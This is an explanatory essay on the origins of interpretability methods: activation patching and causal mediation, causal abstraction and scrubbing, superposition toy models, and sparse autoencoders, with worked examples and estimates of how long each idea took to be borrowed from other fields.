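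Geiger and colleagues described their method in this paper as "not yet formally grounded". They cited Pearl, and a 2017 paper in which Thomas Icard showed how to treat a computer program as a causal model. They first drew on the theory of causal abstraction a year later, in the 2021 paper with the adding network, although they are sometimes said to have used it in this one. Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017, and Beckers and Halpern in 2019, had worked out when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a more detailed one. In the version that Geiger and colleagues used, a researcher sorts the detailed model's variables into groups and matches the groups to variables in the simple model. The summary is faithful if every intervention on a group has the same result as the matching intervention on the simple model. For the adding network, this means that every swap at L must give the predicted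 answer for every pair of inputs, and so must every swap at the location that holds z.

They used the theory to compare two networks on logically intricate sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT got 88 percent right, and its internal vectors partly matched an algorithm that builds up the answer phrase by phrase. An older kind of recurrent network got 46 percent right, and its vectors did not match the algorithm.

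Causal abstraction is a second import, again on first-grade evidence, because the 2021 paper presents its method as an application of the theory. Icard, who had worked on the source side, co-wrote it. Both the source lag and the opportunity lag are four years counting from Rubenstein and colleagues, or two years counting from Beckers and Halpern, whose definition the 2021 paper used. The source lag was 19 years for mediation analysis and at most four for causal abstraction, but once transformers existed, researchers took about equally long to apply each.

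Two entries describe this history better than one, because the two groups took different ideas from different publications and a researcher can use either idea without the other. A patch and an interchange intervention are the same operation, which is a reason to count a single advance. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, proposed treating the two terms as synonyms and showed that mediation analysis is a special case of abstraction, in which the simple model is a chain of three variables. But they unified the ideas after both borrowings.

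### Causal tracing and path patching

Patching became widely known through Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who used it to find where the largest version of GPT-2 recalls facts. Their procedure, causal tracing, has three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the words "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the prediction. In the third run they add the noise again but restore one activation, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. The indirect effect of that activation is

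IE = P(Seattle | noise, one clean activation) − P(Seattle | noise)

which is Pearl's formula with the noisy prompt as x\*.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, then edited facts by changing the weights of one such MLP.

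They also tested whether the effect had to pass through the MLPs. When they restored an early activation but froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, activations in the lowest layers lost their effect. Freezing attention in the same way made no such difference. For this experiment they cited another part of Pearl's 2001 paper, on effects that travel along particular paths.

A small calculation shows why paths need separate treatment. Suppose an early component computes z = x, a later one computes w = z + x, and the output is y = z × w. With x = 1 the output is 2, and with x = 2 it is 8. Copying the value of w from the second run into the first gives 1 × 4 = 4, an increase of 2. This increase combines two routes from x to w, one direct and one through z. To isolate the route from x through z to w to the output, we compute w from the new z and the old x, which gives w = 2 + 1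 = 3, and keep the old z in the final product. The output is then 1 × 3 = 3, so this route accounts for an increase of 1.

Pearl defined path-specific effects this way, by changing some of the inputs to each equation and holding the others at their old values. Interpretability researchers call the procedure path patching. Wang and colleagues used it in 2022 to work out how attention heads in GPT-2 jointly identify the indirect object of a sentence, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed it further in 2023. Path patching is best treated as an extension of the first import, because Vig and colleagues had already recommended path-specific effects as a next step in 2020, and Meng and colleagues had credited Pearl for their version. This part of Pearl's paper took 21 years to reach transformers, two years longer than the basic definition.

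### How the credit moved

Neel Nanda, a prominent mechanistic researcher, wrote the newcomers' guide that credited activation patching to a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe pointed out that Nanda counted patching as mechanistic interpretability but not the fact-editing method from the same paper, even though that method depends on patching. Meng and colleagues had cited Pearl as well as Vig and colleagues when they introduced causal tracing, so the misattribution was not their fault.

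The variety of names probably made the mistake easier. By 2022 the same basic operation had appeared under the names causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention and causal tracing, and someone who learned it as activation patching had no obvious reason to search for the others. Activation patching, the newer name, has also become ambiguous. Geiger and colleagues found that some researchers also use it for ablations, and others for arbitrary changes to an activation.

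The guide's attribution would lengthen the lag and also hide the borrowing, because a reader who traced patching back only to a paper on editing facts could think it was invented within interpretability. The guide is still useful as evidence of uptake. By 2022 this popular introduction was presenting patching as a standard method in the field, so the uptake lag was about two years.

Causal abstraction has no such date. Geiger and colleagues and a growing number of others use it, but many more people perform the swaps than use the theory to work out what the swaps establish. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that mechanistic researchers rarely mention causality, and that few had adopted the strict standard, favored by some causal researchers, that an explanation must cover the whole route from input to output.

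### Did causal scrubbing reinvent causal abstraction?

In 2022 Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of how a network does something. Like causal abstraction, it starts from a simple causal model and a proposal about which parts of the network correspond to which variables in the model. The two methods differ in which activations the researcher swaps in.

In the adding network, the hypothesis is that L holds x + y. To scrub the run on (1, 2, 3), a researcher replaces the activation at L with one from an input that has the same subtotal, such as (2, 1, 8). If the hypothesis is right, the output should still be 6. Wherever the hypothesis implies that a connection doesn't matter, the researcher substitutes an activation from a random input. These random replacements are essential because if L did nothing and the subtotal traveled by another route, swapping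 L alone would leave the output at 6 and the false hypothesis would pass. The random replacements would disrupt the other route and expose the error.

An interchange intervention tests for a predicted change, from 6 to 12, while scrubbing tests whether the model still performs as well. Geiger and colleagues drew the same distinction more formally. Scrubbing uses the simple model only to choose which inputs to swap in and never intervenes on it, so the test doesn't establish that interventions on the two models correspond. Geiger's group could still describe scrubbing within their theory, but only as a kind of ablation, which means removing or scrambling a component.

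Causal scrubbing therefore partly overlaps with causal abstraction. The resemblance alone can't show whether Chan and colleagues developed the shared part independently, and Geiger and colleagues' later comparison is only grade-five evidence. Either way, the number of imports would be the same, because causal abstraction had been part of interpretability since 2021 and even a complete reinvention would have been a rediscovery within the field.

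### What researchers have not borrowed

Causal inference also has rules about which conclusions an experiment can support, and several recent papers argue that interpretability researchers have neglected them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to begin by stating the estimand, the exact quantity they are trying to measure. The question "What does this head do?" doesn't specify an estimand, so a researcher might instead ask how much replacing the head's output changes the rate of refusals on a particular set of prompts.

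The second neglected topic is identifiability, or whether the evidence rules out other answers. If a behavior disappears when a circuit is removed, the removal had an effect, but a different circuit might pass the same test. The third is transportability, the conditions under which a finding from one population holds in another. Suppose a researcher finds an activation that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Joshi and colleagues would accept that changing it affects refusals on the tested prompts, but not that it is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will work against new ways of tricking the model.

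Their argument is weaker when they say that what a model would have done on the same prompt, under an intervention nobody performed, is largely unverifiable. That is true in medicine, but with a network a researcher can usually go back and perform the intervention, which was the advantage that Vig and colleagues stressed in 2020. Verification is still difficult when the question is about a concept rather than a specific activation. To learn what a model would have done if it had recognized a request as harmful, a researcher must first know which change to the activations would alter that recognition and nothing else.

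Hu and colleagues also distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. The measured effect of a patch can depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt and which output score they use. When researchers remove an attention head, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss, by amounts that vary with the input. Neuroscientists have met the same problem in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song area disrupts singing immediately, yet birds with permanent damage to that area recover their song. An experimenter who had tried only one of these interventions would have misjudged what the area does.

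Proponents of what they call pragmatic interpretability doubt that the field needs all this. They propose to judge methods by measurable success on useful tasks instead of by whether they explain the model. Joshi and colleagues reply that no one can tell from success on a test set when a method will fail elsewhere, which is the question transportability addresses. Their reply is strong for safety work, where the situations that matter most are often not in any test set.

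Borrowing more would not always be enough, because some of the theory did not fit neural networks. Existing versions of causal abstraction required each high-level variable to have its own separate set of low-level variables, but features in a network share neurons. Geiger and colleagues had to extend the theory with a more general kind of intervention, which modifies a variable's mechanism instead of replacing it. This lets a researcher change one feature without changing the others on the same neurons.

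## Toy models of superposition, part old idea and part new experiment

Superposition is a widely accepted explanation of why features share neurons. According to this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of m dimensions has room for only m exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

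Superposition is only one cause of polysemantic neurons. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three others. In one, the features are exactly perpendicular, but their directions don't line up with single neurons. Lecomte and others showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that favors sparse activity, as *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recounts.

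Nobody has a list of the true features of a trained network, so it is hard to check whether they outnumber its neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by making up the features and training a very small network to store them.

### The model

The input x is a list of n feature values, which stand for the activations of an imaginary larger network with one neuron per feature. The small network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is less than n. It then tries to reconstruct the list with the same weights:

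x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, and b is a list of constants called biases. On any input, a feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which determines how heavily training penalizes errors in reconstructing it:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Before the bias and the ReLU, the output for feature j is the sum of (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)xᵢ over all features i, so the dot products between different directions measure interference. For a network without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier analysis by Saxe and others, which gives roughly

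L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In the linear case, storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU changes this balance because it replaces negative numbers with zero. When only one feature is active, negative interference adds nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias can remove small positive interference as well.

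### Five features in two dimensions

In the paper's first example, a network had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and left out the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

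Neighboring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, neighbors have a dot product of 0.31 and non-neighbors have a dot product of −0.81. When feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are absent, the five sums are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. Lengthening every direction to 1.2 and setting every bias to −0.45 would also remove the 0.31s and give a perfect answer. But those settings would turn an input of 0.5 into an output of 0.28, so a smaller bias is a better compromise, and the trained networks had a slight one.

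The pentagon fails badly when two features that are not neighbors are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both 1, a network with no bias outputs only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. Two or more of the five features are active on about 8 percent of inputs at 90 percent sparsity, and on 26 percent at 80 percent sparsity.

### Phase changes and geometric shapes

To find out where superposition begins, Elhage and colleagues studied two features in one dimension. Such a network can keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let the importances be 1 and I, with I no greater than 1. Ignoring the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4) on average, because the best the network can do is output the feature's mean. Storing both, with no bias, costs nothing unless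 both are active, and (1 + I)p²/6 on average. Superposition is therefore cheaper when

p < 4I/(5I + 2)

For equally important features, this means any p below 0.57. If the second feature is a tenth as important, p must be below 0.16. The best arrangement switches abruptly where the two losses cross, which physicists would call a first-order phase change.

Elhage and colleagues drew one phase diagram of this kind from theory and another from trained networks, training ten for each combination of sparsity and importance. Both diagrams had sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version of the model without biases and found a fourth outcome. When both features are important and often active, the network may represent them with the same direction and confuse them.

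With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the researchers measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature that shares its dimension with no other feature scores 1, and each of two features pointing in opposite directions scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes, including 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle and 2/5 for a pentagon. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves.

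Making the features less uniform distorted the shapes. When the researchers made one of five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly from a pentagon to two opposite pairs, which left out the rare feature. The models tended to give perpendicular directions to features that always occurred together and opposite directions to features that never did. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the geometry would.

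### Evidence from real networks

Elhage and colleagues pointed to two observations consistent with superposition. In InceptionV1, the proportion of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, as expected if deeper layers detect rarer features. In language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because that layer makes rare distinctions, such as between the German word "die" and the English one. This evidence is indirect, since polysemantic neurons can have other causes. A more direct test is to recover the hidden features. Elhage and colleagues later added a report from Sharkey and two others, whose first attempt to do this on a small language model was inconclusive.

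Two of the follow-up projects in 2025 still studied superposition in toy models rather than real language models. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied connections that exist between features only because the features share dimensions. They consider these connections a central obstacle to moving from explaining one output to explaining the whole model. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein spent about 30 hours trying variants of the five-feature network and stressed that they were not confident in the results.

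### Where the idea could have come from

The oldest candidate source for superposition is the distributed representation, which Hinton and other connectionists described in 1986. Each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps to represent many items. Smolensky showed in 1990 how to add such patterns together on the same units. The course page *Geometry of Distributed Representations* presents the toy model as an example of this tradition. But connectionism is part of interpretability's own history, so this origin doesn't count as a borrowing from another field.

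Thorpe (1989), an outside source on codes in the brain, used an example of 16 objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colors. A code with one neuron per object needs 16 neurons, and a code with one neuron per shape and one per color needs eight. A dense code, which gives each object a different on-off pattern, needs only four. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argued that people call both of the smaller codes "distributed" although they rely on competing strategies. The eight-neuron code combines independent features, while the four-neuron code packs in more objects than it has neurons, and only the second strategy is superposition. Olah did not claim the distinction was new and asked readers for earlier references.

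Elhage and colleagues cited Thorpe in 2022 and discussed his example at length, but as related work, which is grade-five evidence. They also noted that their theory depends on how often features occur together, which was not a central concept in the neuroscience they had read.

Mixed selectivity, the neuroscientists' name for polysemantic responses, is a weaker candidate for the source of the idea, because it is an observation and superposition is one explanation of it. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) cites no study of mixed selectivity, so the only evidence of borrowing is that the two ideas are similar.

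#### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is a much closer precedent for superposition. In 2006 David Donoho, and separately Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, showed how to reconstruct a signal from far fewer measurements than it has entries, provided that most of the entries are zero. If k of the signal's n entries are nonzero, the number of measurements needed is proportional to k log(n/k). For 10 nonzero entries out of 10,000, k log(n/k) is about 69, so a modest multiple of 69 measurements is enough to recover all 10,000 entries. In superposition, the features correspond to the signal's entries and the neurons to the measurements.

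In their introduction, Elhage and colleagues called superposition and compressed sensing very closely related, and they used compressed sensing to argue that superposition was plausible. It also led them to expect that the columns of W would be nearly perpendicular, which was part of the reason they designed the model to use Wᵀ to undo W. Other connections seem to have come after the experiments. They thanked Piotr Indyk, who had helped prove a lower bound in compressed sensing, for discussing how their results might relate to his field. Applied to the toy model, that bound limits the number of features per dimension to a constant times 1/(p log(1/p)), where p is the probability that a feature is active. Without the constant, this is about 22 for features that are active 1 percent of the time and about 145 for those active 0.1 percent of the time.

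According to "Toy Models of Superposition", the hypothesis arose because researchers had found polysemantic neurons, and superposition seemed one of the most plausible explanations. The paper does not name compressed sensing as the origin.

#### Word senses, and what readers pointed out

In 2016 Arora and others suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings might be a superposition of one vector per meaning. The first version of the toy-model paper does not cite them. In the revised web version, Elhage and colleagues called the 2016 work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they knew of, and thanked two readers for pointing out related work they had missed.

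The idea may still have reached the toy-model paper indirectly, by a route entirely within neural network research. In a 2016 blog post, Gabriel Goh explored Arora's proposal in more detail and extended it to other kinds of vectors. Sharkey considers the post perhaps the first statement of the superposition hypothesis. Goh later co-wrote *Zoom In*, which used the term "superposition" in 2020, and gave feedback on the toy-model paper.

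The revised *Toy Models of Superposition* lists other precedents that readers found. Mathematicians who study frames, a generalization of coordinate systems, already knew the triangular arrangement as the "Mercedes-Benz frame". Theoretical neuroscientists had built vector symbolic architectures, which store symbols as nearly perpendicular vectors and add them together. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) had worked out the capacity of such memories, and used the word "superposition", in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*. Their vectors were random, whereas the toy model learns its directions during training. *Relational Composition* (2024) argues that this older work on combining vectors may hold clues that interpretability researchers have not yet used.

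### The dispute over entanglement

In 2023 Stephen Casper argued that work on polysemanticity and superposition had largely renamed the older study of entanglement. Yoshua Bengio and others had written in 2012 about representations that mix several factors, and many researchers had since tried to train networks to disentangle those factors. Casper thought the new vocabulary had left two groups working on the same problem in isolation. *Zoom In* had mentioned disentanglement only briefly and without citations, though Casper found the 2022 paper's discussion much more thorough.

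One commenter replied that reframing an old idea can be valuable in itself. In their revised version, Elhage and colleagues explained more specifically how superposition differs from disentanglement. Disentanglement researchers typically start with a generative model whose coordinates mean nothing individually, and try to make each one stand for something like lighting or rotation. Many neurons in ordinary networks have clear meanings without any effort to produce them, so the polysemantic ones are an anomaly to explain. Disentanglement research also tends to assume that a few important factors account for the data, while superposition concerns large numbers of rare features.

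Casper was right about credit, since he named Arora's paper as the first to use "superposition" in this sense and the original reference list omits it. The charge of renaming is fair for "polysemanticity", which describes much the same observation as "entanglement", but less fair for the toy model, which predicts when a network will mix features. Even if Casper were entirely right, this would be a rediscovery within the field and would not add to the count of borrowings.

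### A mixed case

| Possible source | Year | Another discipline? | Grade of evidence | Years until 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and others, distributed representations | 1986 | No | 6 | 36 |
| Thorpe, dense codes | 1989 | Yes | 5 | 33 |
| Smolensky, adding patterns together | 1990 | No | 6 | 32 |
| Mixed selectivity | 1998 | Yes | 6 | 24 |
| Compressed sensing | 2006 | Yes | 3 | 16 |
| Arora and others, word senses | 2016 | No | 5 | 6 |

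Other disciplines already knew that many sparse features can share a few dimensions. Under the strict rule, this idea is a convergent reinvention, because the researchers said polysemantic neurons led them to it. Under the lenient rule it is an import, because they used the terms and formulas of compressed sensing. The experiment is native to interpretability. The researchers built a network whose training determines whether superposition occurs, and diagrammed the conditions under which it does. In compressed sensing, an engineer picks a suitable measurement matrix and tries to recover the whole signal, whereas the toy model learns its matrix in training and may drop unimportant features.

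Compressed sensing has phase changes too. As the signal becomes less sparse or the measurements fewer, recovery goes abruptly from almost certain to almost impossible. That boundary concerns recovery of the entire signal, whereas the boundaries in the toy model separate different ways of storing one feature and depend on that feature's importance. Elhage and colleagues called the parallel "suspicious" but could not connect the two. If someone does, the only part of the work that originated in interpretability will be the demonstration that ordinary training finds these arrangements.

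With compressed sensing as the source, the source lag is 16 years. The opportunity lag, counted from the deep image networks of 2012, is ten years, and would be the same if the source were Thorpe or mixed selectivity. The native half has the same ten-year lag. By Sharkey's account, Olah was probably the first to explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in 2018. Dating the concept from then would shorten its source lag to 12 years and its opportunity lag to six. Uptake was almost immediate, as researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI had already replicated parts of the work when the paper came out.

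## Sparse dictionaries, from neuroscience and signal processing

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, researchers need a way to recover the features from the activations. They know neither the feature directions nor how strongly each feature is active on a given input. Neuroscientists worked on a problem of the same form in the 1990s, and their solution, sparse coding, is the basis of the sparse autoencoder.

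### Sparse coding

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether edge-detecting cells like those that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex would result from an economical way of describing natural images. They assumed that every image is a weighted sum of patterns from a fixed set, which researchers now call a dictionary, and that any one image needs only a few of them. If x is the image, dᵢ are the dictionary entries and cᵢ are their weights, or coefficients, the method minimizes (leaving out a scaling constant)

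L = ‖x − Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(cᵢ)

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the image, and the second penalizes using many entries to rebuild it, with λ setting the weight of the second penalty. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of S with similar results. Interpretability researchers later made the most use of the simplest version, the absolute value |c|, under the name L1 penalty.

For each image, the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the coefficients that give the lowest loss. After every hundred images, it adjusts the dictionary slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field first tested it on artificial images made from components they had chosen, and it recovered those components. They then trained it on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the 192 dictionary entries had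 become short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the receptive fields of real cells. Principal component analysis, the standard alternative, produced patterns that mostly did not resemble receptive fields in the cortex.

That dictionary had fewer entries than a patch has pixels. Their follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined the case that matters for superposition, an overcomplete dictionary, which has more entries than the data has effective dimensions. Such a dictionary can describe the same input exactly in many ways, and the sparsity penalty determines which one is used. An entry that resembles the input may get a coefficient of zero because another entry fits better.

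### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals both 2 × d₃ and 1.2 × d₁ + 1.6 × d₂. The coefficients add up to 2 in the first expression and 2.8 in the second, so the L1 penalty favors the first.

With λ = 0.4, the search returns the coefficients 0, 0 and 1.8. The last is slightly below 2 because lowering it from 2 to 1.8 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the squared error. The loss is 0.2² + 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.76, compared with 0.80 for a perfect reconstruction. The L1 penalty shrinks every active coefficient in this way.

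A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a formula. It is a small network with one hidden layer, and it learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder computes all the coefficients in one pass, and its decoder adds up the dictionary entries:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ

Training minimizes the same loss, but adjusts W, b and the dictionary together. After training, finding the coefficients for a new input takes one matrix multiplication. In the example, we can choose by hand an encoder with rows (1, −3/4), (−4/3, 1) and (1, 1) and biases 0, 0 and −1. For the activation (1.2, 1.6), it gives 0, 0 and 1.2 + 1.6 − 1 = 1.8, the same coefficients as the search, but it does worse on other inputs.

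| Activation | True features | Coefficients from search | Coefficients from one encoder pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2 × d₃ | 0, 0, 1.8 | 0, 0, 1.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 × d₃ | 0, 0, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.4 |
| (2, 0) | 2 × d₁ | 1.8, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |

In the last row, the encoder's output includes a feature that is absent from the input. Its third unit only takes a weighted sum and applies a cutoff, so it cannot distinguish a moderate amount of d₃ from a large amount of d₁. The search avoids this mistake because it considers the entries together and can leave one out when others already account for the input. Directions in a real layer, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, can overlap far less than these three, but a single pass is still an approximation.

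### Word vectors

Language researchers were the first to use sparse coding to interpret learned representations. They applied it to word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The individual numbers have no recognizable meaning. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, converted 300-number vectors into 3,000-number vectors in which 91 percent of the entries were zero. They wanted representations closer to the discrete categories that linguists use, such as classes of related words.

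To test whether the new dimensions made sense, Faruqui and colleagues showed people five words, four that ranked highest on one dimension and a fifth that did not belong. In one set, "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder was "identity". People picked the intruder 57 percent of the time with the original vectors and 71 percent with the sparse ones, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Faruqui and colleagues cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper and explained that researchers in other domains had used sparse, overcomplete representations to make data easier to interpret.

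A year later Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used the technique to separate the meanings of ambiguous words. Their dictionary of about 2,000 entries split the vector for "tie" into directions for clothing, drawn matches and other meanings. They credited Faruqui and colleagues with part of the inspiration. For the method itself, they pointed to its use in neuroscience, again citing the 1997 paper. Similar work continued for some years, and *Word Equations* (2020) expressed "reefs" as a mixture that included 0.68 of "islands", 0.25 of "rocks" and 0.18 of "oysters".

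### Four arrivals in transformers

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied sparse coding to the residual stream of BERT, with one dictionary for all 12 layers. They found the coefficients by search, using FISTA, a fast algorithm Beck and Teboulle had published in 2009. They presented their work as an extension of research on word vectors, citing Faruqui and Arora. But one of the four authors was Bruno Olshausen, a founder of sparse coding who had co-written the 1996 paper and by then worked at a center for theoretical neuroscience in Berkeley.

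One of their dictionary entries responded to the word "left". At the input it was active for every sense of the word, but by the fourth layer it was active only for the verb, as in "he has left". This entry's coefficient alone identified the verb about as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech (F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 96.5 and 96.3 percent). Another entry, which nobody had been looking for, responded to unit conversions such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)".

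The paper did not prompt much similar work. Yun and colleagues offered a way to visualize transformers, and in 2021 few people were trying to solve superposition. That changed with *Toy Models of Superposition* in September 2022, which named dictionary learning as one of three possible solutions. In December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the AI safety company Conjecture, published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They cited Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper but replaced the search with an autoencoder. Like Olshausen and Field, they began with artificial data whose features they knew. Their data had twice as many features as dimensions. To their slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered the true features even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary.

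The team guessed, with many caveats, that 256 dimensions might hold over 100,000 features, based on inconclusive results from a small language model. If so, extracting a large model's features could take more compute than training it. One author later regretted giving the figure, which many readers had taken too seriously, and suspected that the team had not trained its autoencoders for long enough.

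Two groups took up the method in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) built directly on the Conjecture report and also cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper and Yun and colleagues. Sharkey supervised the project. The group scored features automatically by having one language model describe a feature from examples and another use the description to predict where else the feature would be active. On average, the features scored higher than neurons or principal components, though only barely in the last layer. Individual scores, which are correlations, varied widely, from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five features in one dictionary.

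Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, published the following month, went much further with a much simpler model, a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors to find between 512 and 131,072 features. After trying several classic search methods, they preferred the autoencoder because it could handle more data and was less likely to be "too strong". A powerful search might recover features that the model could not extract from its activations, whereas an autoencoder's encoder resembles the model's own layers.

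Their best example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64 text, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One preferred letters and another preferred digits. The researchers understood the third only after they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start. The typical feature had a close match there, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

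Bricken and colleagues acknowledged the earlier work on word vectors, Yun and colleagues' paper and the Conjecture report. They gave Sharkey's group particular credit for concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Bricken's group was still pursuing several approaches. They mainly added persuasive evidence, including thousands of features that anyone could browse and close studies of how individual features affected the model's output. Neel Nanda replicated the main results for the publication and released trained autoencoders and a tutorial, which made it easy for others to start.

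### Classification and dates

Sparse coding is an import under both the strict and the lenient rule. Faruqui and colleagues drew on its use in other fields and named the source, which is first-grade evidence. Olshausen co-wrote the 2021 paper, which is second-grade evidence. The autoencoder was not an import, since neural network researchers had developed it, but it is too small a change to make this a mixed case. Researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on word vectors before anyone tried them on transformers.

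The source date is 1996 and the first use on a transformer came in 2021, a source lag of 25 years. The opportunity lag, counted from 2017, is four years. Uptake came in 2023, two years after first use. If we counted word vectors as the inside of a network, first use would be 2015 and the source lag would be 19 years. The opportunity lag would be two years, counted from the 2013 release of word2vec, which made learned word vectors popular.

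The time saved by borrowing the method is harder to establish. In a later review of the Conjecture report, a co-author guessed that the report had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. The low figure is plausible because Bricken's group was already exploring dictionary learning independently.

Neuroscientists have also adopted similar networks for their recordings. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, described a sparse autoencoder that separates the mixed signals of single brain cells. For example, it splits the responses of dopamine neurons into how good an event is and how noticeable it is. Ba's group built the network by turning the steps of a search into layers, which puts it between the original algorithm and a single encoder pass. Ba noted that this work began before sparse autoencoders became popular for language models.

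### What large models required

Researchers soon borrowed again to stop the L1 penalty from shrinking coefficients. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) proposed a network that keeps only the k largest hidden activations and sets the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey developed it for image classification, partly because conventional sparse coding was too slow for large problems. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied the rule to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) and credited Makhzani and Frey.

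In the worked example, we can use the three feature directions as the encoder's rows and keep only the largest result. The activation (1.2, 1.6) gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, which becomes 0, 0 and 2.0. This is exactly right, with no shrinkage, and so are the results for the other two inputs in the table. The rule's weakness is that k is the same for every input. With k = 1, an activation of (1, 1), made from one unit each of d₁ and d₂, comes out as 1.4 × d₃.

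The top-k rule took 11 years to reach transformers, but it does not count as an import because Makhzani and Frey were studying artificial networks. Interpretability researchers already knew of their paper in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues cited it as an attempt to make a network's own units easier to interpret, not as a way to improve the autoencoder they were training.

Scaling up also raised problems that the older literature had not solved. The worst was dead features, which stop responding to any input during training and so waste capacity. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. At a larger scale, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features could die. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trained dead features to reconstruct the error left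 by the live ones. In their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations, only 7 percent of features were dead.

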